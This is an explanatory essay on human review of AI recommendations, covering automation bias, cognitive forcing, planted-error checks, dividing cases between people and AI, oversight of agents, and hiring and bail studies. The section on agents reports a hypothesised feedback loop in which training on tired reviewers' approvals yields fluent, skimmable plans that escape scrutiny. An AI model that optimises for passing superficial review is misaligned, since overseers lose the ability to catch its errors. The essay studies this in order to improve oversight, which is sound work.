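When people had AI and money was at stake, their average confidence was 73.5. If that reflects how likely they thought they were to be right, most of them expected to gain by answering, so the penalty for mistakes gave them little reason to hold back. But the rates in the table imply that, when the researchers repeated the stakes at each question, people with AI lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without it.

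#### Was it unreasonable to believe the AI?

Delegating can be sensible even when the advice turns out to be wrong, because it depends on what people know at the time. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the results can't reflect sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. Someone who knows little about a film and has had mostly good experiences with chatbots has some reason to accept the answer. The experiments are better evidence of how people behave when an AI fails without warning than of how irrational people are.

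The use of film questions also limits how widely the results apply, since a wrong answer cost participants ten cents at most. The researchers didn't test advice that was usually right or record whether people checked answers elsewhere. IBM Think notes that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. Capraro told IBM Think in an interview that people generally combine a human adviser's opinion with their own, while these participants seemed to outsource the judgement. But none of the five experiments included a human adviser, and many participants probably had no opinion of their own to combine with the advice.

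### What a signed statement proves

Hospitals and employers can ask reviewers to sign a statement that they examined the case and reached their own decision. Many of the analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial could have signed one honestly, because they remembered their decisions, could give respectable reasons for them, and often felt that the recommendation was their own.

How much a signature reveals depends on how much more often people sign after deliberating than after deferring:

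$$\frac{P(\text{deliberated} \mid \text{signed})}{P(\text{deferred} \mid \text{signed})} = \frac{P(\text{deliberated})}{P(\text{deferred})} \times \frac{P(\text{signs} \mid \text{deliberated})}{P(\text{signs} \mid \text{deferred})}$$

Suppose a hospital thinks its nurses deliberate over half of the AI's triage recommendations. If nurses sign a statement that they deliberated in 99% of the cases where they did and 90% of the cases where they deferred, a signature raises the probability that a nurse deliberated from 50% to only 52%. Threatening to punish false statements would help only if the nurses could tell that they had deferred.

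Requiring a nurse to write down her reasons gives only limited evidence that she weighed the AI's recommendation, because she can copy the AI's reasons or find her own after accepting it. A reason based on something in the patient's record that the AI never mentioned would at least show that she had looked at the record. Asking her how much she relied on the AI wouldn't show for certain whether she weighed its recommendation either. Turner concludes from the trial that such questions don't give a complete picture of the AI's influence.

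A signature can still establish who is responsible for a decision. To find out whether the signed statements are accurate, an employer would need other evidence. It could take pairs of equally strong applicants, flip a coin to decide which one the software ranks higher, and see how often recruiters choose the higher-ranked one. This would show how much the ranking influenced the recruiters as a group, but not which of them had signed a false statement.

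## Which changes to the work make people think before they accept?

An employer can change the task so that accepting a recommendation without thinking is harder or less attractive. A signed statement comes too late to affect how a reviewer made her decision. The table shows four changes to a triage nurse's task and how each might supply the motivation or opportunity that deliberation requires under the MODE model.

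| Change | What the nurse would notice | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | She has to enter a triage level before the AI's appears | She has to form a view, even if she isn't very motivated |
| Answer on request | The AI's level stays hidden until she clicks a button | She has a chance to think before she sees an answer |
| Evidence or questions only | The software lists signs for and against each level, or asks what would change her mind | Checking takes less effort, and there is no answer to copy |
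| Planted errors | Some recommendations are deliberately wrong, and she later learns which ones she missed | She has more reason to check |

Asking people to make their own judgment first and showing the AI's answer only on request are both forms of cognitive forcing, but neither can make a nurse care about the result. She could enter level 3 for every patient and then switch to whatever the AI recommends.

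### The first experiment on cognitive forcing with AI

Clinicians already used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They analysed data from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals online. For each meal, participants were asked to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

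Some people worked without AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score when the AI was unsure. In the three cognitive forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. The table gives the results for the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
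|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and recovered a little under half of the accuracy people had lost because of the advice. They still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. For the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

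Forcing also hardly changed accuracy across all questions. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that they chose the right ingredient on about 67% of those questions, compared with 72% when they saw the suggestion immediately. This five-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it is real, then given the 19-point gain when the AI was wrong, forcing improves accuracy only when more than about one recommendation in five is wrong (5 ÷ (5 + 19) ≈ 0.21). With an AI that is right 95% of the time, it would lower accuracy by almost four points.

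The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether making a choice first does more than an enforced pause.

#### Did people dislike it?

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they trusted the AI only slightly less and were only slightly less keen to use the system often, and neither of these last two differences was significant. People who trusted or liked a system more also did worse when the AI was wrong. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because more trusting people may follow wrong advice more often whatever the design.

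The researchers also compared people who scored high and low on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely right decisions from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups got much better at choosing the ingredient to remove, going from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. High scorers therefore benefited more only when they also had to find the best replacement. This was harder because when the AI picked the wrong ingredient, the replacements it suggested were for that ingredient too.

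### Results with language models and in medicine

When a language model produces a long draft, a person can't easily write her own version first. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about the AI's plan instead. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. For each task, people saw the AI's proposed steps and a draft based on them. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

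One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to answer "what if" questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel more demanding. Asking both kinds of question may have been no better than asking neither. Users rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to which design worked.

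People who answered questions about assumptions were more likely than the control group to change their rating of how ready a draft was (p = .03), but the association was weak (0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1).

The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, yet 60 people finished the experiment in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If less careful people had dropped out of the assumptions group, its results would look better than they should. However, 59 people finished in the group that answered both kinds of question, so the questions about assumptions probably didn't drive people away.

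Cognitive forcing has failed in other settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work by Choi and others as evidence that forcing can make automation bias worse. That work aimed to reduce the harm from language models' false claims by having people read, highlight or formulate an answer first.

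The results may be mixed because forcing gives people time to use what they know but doesn't teach them anything. People in the meal experiment could often find the right ingredient on their own, but someone predicting whether a patient will become violent may have no good answer of her own to compare with the AI's. The clinicians in the ear-disease study had relevant expertise and made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. However, no group saw the AI's diagnosis first, so the study can't show how much the order helped.

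### Evidence without a recommendation

A person who makes her own judgment before seeing the AI's answer must still decide what to make of that answer. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that this leads to backward reasoning, in which she starts from a conclusion and tries to make sense of it. She may also be anchored to her own first answer, which could lead her to reject good advice, as people often did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled.

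Holmberg and colleagues discuss two alternatives that involve the software earlier. "Evaluative AI" presents evidence for and against several possible answers without recommending one. A "reflection machine" asks questions about the person's own reasoning. For the 81-year-old with a fever, evaluative AI might list the fast pulse as a reason for level 2 and normal blood pressure as a reason for level 3. A reflection machine might ask the nurse which finding led her to choose level 3.

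The nurse can still defer to the software's choice of evidence, even though it never gives a triage level for her to copy. If it lists five signs for level 2 and one for level 3, she may treat the longer list as a recommendation. If it leaves out an important drug, she may not look for it. Holmberg and colleagues' argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

Withholding part of the answer can also make checking harder. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw a partial AI solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw a complete solution. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that people catch more mistakes when they can check an answer easily. A nurse may need to think for herself, but reconstructing the AI's reasoning is a different task and may not be worth her time.

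### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

When an AI is nearly always right, a reviewer can go weeks without finding a mistake, and checking starts to seem pointless. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, to test whether reviewers still catch them. An employer could give reviewers who miss them a break, different work or more training.

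Planted errors can also give people more reason to check. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time, a check takes one minute, and a nurse would spend up to 20 minutes to avoid accepting a wrong recommendation. Checking is worth 0.4 minutes to her (0.02 × 20), less than the minute it takes, so she doesn't check. If the hospital replaces a random 5% of recommendations with wrong ones, 6.9% will be wrong. If she minds missing a planted error as much as a real one, checking is then worth about 1.4 minutes, so she should check.

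The nurse now spends 100 minutes on every 100 recommendations to find about two real mistakes. This is worthwhile for the hospital only if each real mistake does more harm than losing about 50 minutes of her time. The hospital also has to correct every planted error she misses before anyone acts on it.

Because the employer knows which errors it planted, it can estimate how often a reviewer accepts wrong recommendations. But it needs to plant many errors to get a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or she may learn to spot only the planted kind. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers in such ways is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results to judge performance. Reviewers might then try to score well on the test and pay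 less attention to the rest of the work.

### Which cases should a person decide?

An employer could also let the AI decide some cases alone and give people the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method for choosing which. Suppose an AI estimates that a statement has probability *x* of being true, and its estimates are well calibrated. If it decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person is right after seeing the AI's estimate. The AI should decide alone when

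$$\max(x,\,1-x) > V(x)$$

and a person should decide otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues call *V* a sufficient statistic because, under their main assumption, the employer doesn't need to know anything else about how people respond. People may be biased, or put in less effort when the AI is confident, as long as *V* captures the effect on their accuracy.

The assumption is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability that the AI gives them, not on its wording or on how the AI arrived at it. A person who sees "70%" has to be equally accurate whether the AI estimated 70% for this statement or averaged its estimates of 50% and 90% for a group of statements. If this holds, an employer can measure *V* once and predict the results of many designs without testing each one.

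Agarwal and colleagues measured *V* in July 2024 by paying 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true. Everyone saw a probability from GPT-4o and could search the web. When the AI's probabilities averaged 57%, the measured *V* implied that people would be right 64% of the time, better than the AI alone. When they averaged 81%, people would be right 79% of the time, so the AI would do better alone. People beat the AI only when its probability was between about 33% and 69%.

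People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. Even so, they did not always follow the AI's confident estimates, and they would have been more accurate if they had. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of this underreliance to people's overconfidence in their own judgment. For example, 29% of the statements people rated as definitely false were true.

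In September 2024, a second experiment with other participants tested the designs. The AI's own accuracy was 73.3%.

| Who decided | Right answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who saw the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

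(The times are averages over all statements, counting zero seconds for those that the AI decided alone.)

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than having people review all of them, and took less than half the time. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining statements added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The AI's confidence was low on those statements, so its probabilities gave people little information.

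The method predicted the accuracy of every design to within 1.6 percentage points. Its largest error was for people without AI, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that statements the AI is confident about are also easier for people, which would slightly violate the assumption.

The result depends on the AI as well as the people. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best design would still give people some of the statements, but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide them all.

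Using the method elsewhere requires cases with known answers, which employers rarely have for rejected applicants. An employer would also have to comply with the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions. *V* could change over time, since a nurse who sees only the cases that confuse the AI might get better at them or lose her sense of what an ordinary case looks like.

### Reliance that builds up over time

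Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, so they can't show what happens after months of use. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research, which found that people relied more on AI over time when it gave direct answers than when it supported their own deliberation. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

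This would mean a design could look good in a short trial because it saves time, yet make people worse at catching mistakes later. But Spatola's article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, describes direct answers only as "associated with" greater reliance, and doesn't specify how long the reliance took to develop.

Letting people decide when to see an answer may not keep them from relying on AI too much. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes research on chess students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked. They learned less than half as much as students whose help the system regulated. They knew they were relying on it too much, but used it more and more. Buçinca and colleagues tested answers on request as one of their forcing designs, but their experiment took only about 15 minutes, and a button that makes people pause at first may become something they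 press automatically.

A hospital could compare how well nurses catch an AI's errors when they judge a case before seeing its answer and when they see the answer right away. To test whether the difference changes over time, it would need to plant equally difficult errors during the first week with a new system and again six months later.

### Does overseeing AI agents wear down the overseer?

An AI agent can make reviewing harder because it takes many steps and may ask for approval repeatedly. In a position paper that draws on other people's research, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise agents gradually lose the skills and alertness the job requires.

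Some of that research concerns skill. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when she has to take over. Mitchell and colleagues also cite initial evidence that people who write essays with language models have less connectivity between parts of the brain. But the evidence doesn't show that these people are worse at finding mistakes, and they were writing with AI, not supervising it.

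The evidence about agents themselves is more relevant. Users who face many requests for approval may stop reading them closely. Experienced software developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes automated tests. These findings suggest that people often oversee agents badly, but they don't show that overseeing agents reduces people's skill, because the developers might have taken the same shortcuts on their first day of using agents. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same people before and after months of overseeing agents, and compare them with people who kept doing the work themselves.

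Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues also predict that if tired reviewers approve plans because they are fluent and easy to skim, and developers count those approvals as success, training could produce more such plans. Reviewers would then scrutinise plans even less. They support parts of this argument with research showing that people prefer AI systems that agree with them, but they call this a potential feedback loop and don't present a case in which it has happened. Developers could interrupt it by having someone independently check a sample of approved plans before using the approvals for training.

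One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent's user has to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

Some of their remedies would help even if overseeing agents doesn't erode skill. They suggest that people regularly do the work without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks. They also suggest limiting approvals to actions that need human judgement, and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. Suppose an agent asks a developer for approval 200 times a day and she spends ten seconds on each request. If only ten of those requests need her judgement, she could spend more than three minutes on each of them in the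 same 33 minutes.

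## When does human review improve the decision?

Even a reviewer who spends three minutes on each request can make the results worse. She will correct some of the AI's mistakes, but she will also reject some correct recommendations, and if the AI is good, she will see far more correct recommendations than mistakes.

### How often the AI has to be wrong

Suppose each case has two possible answers and an AI is wrong in a proportion *e* of them. A reviewer corrects a share *h* of its errors and spoils a share *f* of its right answers. Without her, 1 − *e* of the decisions are right. With her, the share is

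$$(1-e)(1-f) + e\,h$$

so review raises accuracy only if

$$e\,h > (1-e)\,f, \quad \text{or} \quad e > \frac{f}{h+f}$$

In Edakoth and colleagues' study of deliberately hard face pairs, untrained volunteers at the strictest setting rejected 79% of false matches and 33% of genuine ones. At those rates, review raises accuracy only if more than about 29% of the algorithm's matches are false (0.33 ÷ (0.79 + 0.33)). If 100 of 1,000 matches were false, the volunteers would remove 79 of them but also discard 297 genuine matches.

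But arresting an innocent man is worse than missing a match. If a false match costs *K* times as much as a missed one, the threshold becomes

$$e > \frac{f}{K\,h+f}$$

When *K* is 10, review is worthwhile if more than about 4% of matches are false. In the example with 100 false matches, the benefit of the volunteers removing 79 of them would outweigh the harm of discarding 297 genuine ones.

A police search of a large database could easily pass either threshold, because it may return ten innocent people along with one offender. At a passport gate, where almost everyone is who they claim to be, reviewing every match would mostly delay honest travellers.

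The 33% may also be unusually high. Edakoth and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, and nine of each volunteer's 12 pairs showed different people, which may have made volunteers more willing to reject the other three. Trained examiners looking at typical pairs might overturn far fewer correct answers.

#### What changes as the AI improves

A better AI makes fewer errors, so *e* may fall below the threshold. The threshold can also rise if the remaining errors are harder to spot. At the loosest security setting, where volunteers caught 91.5% of false matches, the threshold was about 27%. If they had caught only 40%, it would have been 45%. For a reviewer who overrides at random, *h* equals *f* and the threshold is 50%.

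Reviewers may also check less as the AI improves, as in Dell'Acqua's model. If a reviewer accepts a random half of the recommendations without checking them, both *h* and *f* halve. The threshold stays the same, but any gain or loss from her review is half as large. So when review does more harm than good, deferring more often reduces the harm.

A reviewer can also respond to a better AI by overriding it only when she is more certain. In the table, the volunteers' ability to tell false matches from genuine ones stays fixed (d′ of 1.24), and only how sure they must be before rejecting a match changes. The last two rows use the simplest signal detection model.

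| Readiness to reject | Errors corrected, *h* | Right answers spoiled, *f* | AI error rate above which review raises accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 79% | 33% | 29% |
| Only when fairly sure | 34% | 5% | 13% |
| Only when very sure | 14% | 1% | 7% |

The most cautious reviewer can improve on a fairly accurate AI's decisions, but she misses 86% of its errors, which is too many if each error puts someone in jail.

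### Algorithm aversion

People often override good algorithms more than this condition would justify. The 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues that named algorithm aversion found that people erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err. An algorithm that is wrong 10% of the time has an 88% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 cases, so almost everyone who uses it will see one. If a person's own error rate is 20%, abandoning the algorithm then doubles her mistakes.

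Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. This could be a useful compromise for numerical forecasts, since a small adjustment can't make a good forecast much worse, but it is less useful for yes-or-no decisions.

Later evidence is mixed. Kennedy and colleagues found no algorithm aversion among legal and police professionals, while Almog found that freelancers used AI less when an evaluator could see that they used it. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) argues that experiments on algorithm aversion have neglected the social and organisational setting in which people work.

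Almog also counts studies of hiring managers and bail judges as evidence of algorithm aversion. The studies show people overriding useful advice, but neither tests whether the same people would have accepted that advice from a colleague. The managers and judges may simply have been overconfident.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire whomever they preferred.

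The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Length of stay mattered to the firms because new workers spent their first weeks in paid training, and half of those who left did so within about 99 days. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, and those rated yellow had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who overruled a hiring test more often hired people who left sooner. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a higher-rated applicant went unhired. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job 6% to 7% less time. If managers had overruled the test only when they had information it didn't capture, their hires should have been better.

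The benefit of the test also depended on how often managers overruled it. At workplaces with an average exception rate, introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26%. At those with a rate one standard deviation higher, the gain was only about 9%. (These percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates.)

Some applicants whom a manager had passed over were hired at the same workplace in a later month, so how long they stayed could be compared more directly with how long the applicants chosen over them stayed. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow applicant stayed 4% longer, but that difference could be due to chance.

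Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers, so they couldn't distinguish a green applicant who turned down a job from one the manager rejected. The result held when they considered only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less of a problem. They also found no sign that frequent exceptions brought in more productive workers. But managers chose how often to overrule the test, and some individual exceptions may have been wise.

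### Judges and risk scores

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines who overrides an algorithm well, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the eastern United States. The judges had to release most defendants before trial while minimising misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

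Angelova and colleagues estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they used differences in release rates between judges, to whom the court assigned cases more or less at random. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look unskilled just for releasing more people.

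Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm's. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

#### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and they did so for defendants who looked similar in the data. The two groups had about the same number of years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to have been how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as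 race.

The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. They detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Angelova and colleagues call their evidence about these causes suggestive. If they are right, a court could teach judges what to look for, but it couldn't pick its best reviewers by seniority.

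Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 study of bail also suggests that inconsistency is a problem. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that a model trained to imitate judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did. A likely explanation is that the model copied the judges' general policy without the distractions that affected them in particular cases.

Doctors' departures from written guidelines are similarly varied. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which measurable differences between patients didn't justify most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat. But they also cite a 2022 study in which doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medicines less often than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more.

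#### Limits of the bail results

The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges typically asked the defendant no questions. The study therefore measures what judges add by reading a report, which may be less than they could add by questioning the defendant.

Whether human review helps also depends on the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study by Ben-Michael and others in which the Public Safety Assessment, a common American risk tool, made more mistakes than judges working alone. It seems to have recommended cash bail too readily. In the first randomised field trial of such a tool, with 1,891 cases, judges followed 70% of its recommendations but made mistakes about as often as they did without them.

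Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest that judges over-rely on recommendations. They note that judges often override them and that in one study the recommendations' influence declined over time. But a judge can override often and still defer in many cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

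Public scrutiny can increase compliance without improving decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their previous behavior.

### Do people and AI do better together?

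A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

In the studies that *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises, combining people and AI led to losses when the task was to make a decision and gains when it was to create something. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but it outperformed both the people and the AI when the people were better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall loss or gain.

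The same researchers' *AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to find and analyse new experiments, and covers only generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 results also allowed a comparison with AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the gap to 0.20. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the pattern is much the same as in 2024.

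The comparison is a little unfair to the combination. Researchers who pick the better of two performers after seeing the results will sometimes pick the one that was lucky, which makes the combination look worse. An employer also may not know beforehand whether its staff or its software is better.

Vaccaro and colleagues found smaller losses when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits Agarwal and colleagues' success in dividing statements between people and AI. People also improved more on their solo performance when the AI explained its answers, though they may just have agreed with it more often. A re-analysis of the 2024 data, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), suggests that telling people whether their decisions were right could also help. All these findings come from comparing experiments that also differed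 in other ways.

### Reasons for review besides accuracy

If accuracy were all that mattered, the court in Angelova and colleagues' study should have let only its few best judges override the algorithm. But *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points out that accuracy may not be a judicial system's only goal, or even its most important one.

Human review can also serve answerability, which means that somebody can explain a decision to the person it affects and defend it. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, note that clinicians have an ethical duty to make the final judgement themselves, and show how this duty can discourage the use of a helpful AI. In an example with invented numbers, AI raises the average value of a cancer clinic's decisions from 0.18 to 0.40, but the clinic gets extra blame for any missed cancer that its doctors would have found without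 the AI. After subtracting this blame and adding the smaller credit for successes, the clinic's own payoff with the AI is 0.15, so the clinic is better off without it even though patients are worse off. Requiring doctors to explain their decisions need not discourage AI use if hospitals don't punish mistakes more harshly when AI was involved.

A defendant may also claim a right to have someone consider his own case, and not just the record of people with the same score. Courts have relied on this idea. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* describes rulings by the supreme courts of Indiana in 2010 and Wisconsin in 2016, which allowed risk scores in sentencing because judges could still decide how much weight to give them.

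Considering the person can mean not following an accurate prediction. A judge can accept that a young man is likely to reoffend and still think his youth is a reason for a shorter sentence. *Ghosting the Machine* reports that a risk tool in Virginia would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it consistently. By departing from it, judges reduced some of its harms, along with some of its benefits. But they also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, so discretion doesn't guarantee fair consideration.

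Finally, a person may know facts that the system doesn't have. A clerk may have entered someone else's conviction in the defendant's record, or the defendant may have missed his last court date because he was in hospital. This is partly an argument about accuracy, but it only supports letting a judge override the recommendation because of such facts, not whenever she disagrees with it. Suppose such facts make the recommendation wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases. If a judge with this limited power finds 16 of those cases and mistakenly thinks she has found such a fact in 1% of the others, she corrects 16 decisions and makes at most ten others wrong.

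#### Review in name only

A judge who approves every recommendation without reading it achieves none of these goals. An appeal court can still hold her responsible, but she can't explain why the decision was right for this defendant. Nobody has considered his case, and the wrong conviction stays on his record. Her signature may even make things worse for him, because he may not realise he has anything to contest.

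Review can be a formality for the defendant even when the judge gives the case some thought. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges read a report on each defendant and overrode almost one recommendation in five. But they had usually decided before the defendant appeared by video from jail, so anything he said was unlikely to change the decision.

These arguments support review only where the reviewer has the time, information and authority to change the decision. A court with too few judges to review every case this way could automate routine releases and hold longer hearings for defendants who object. It would also have to show each defendant his record and help him check it, because he can't object to a mistake in a record he hasn't seen.
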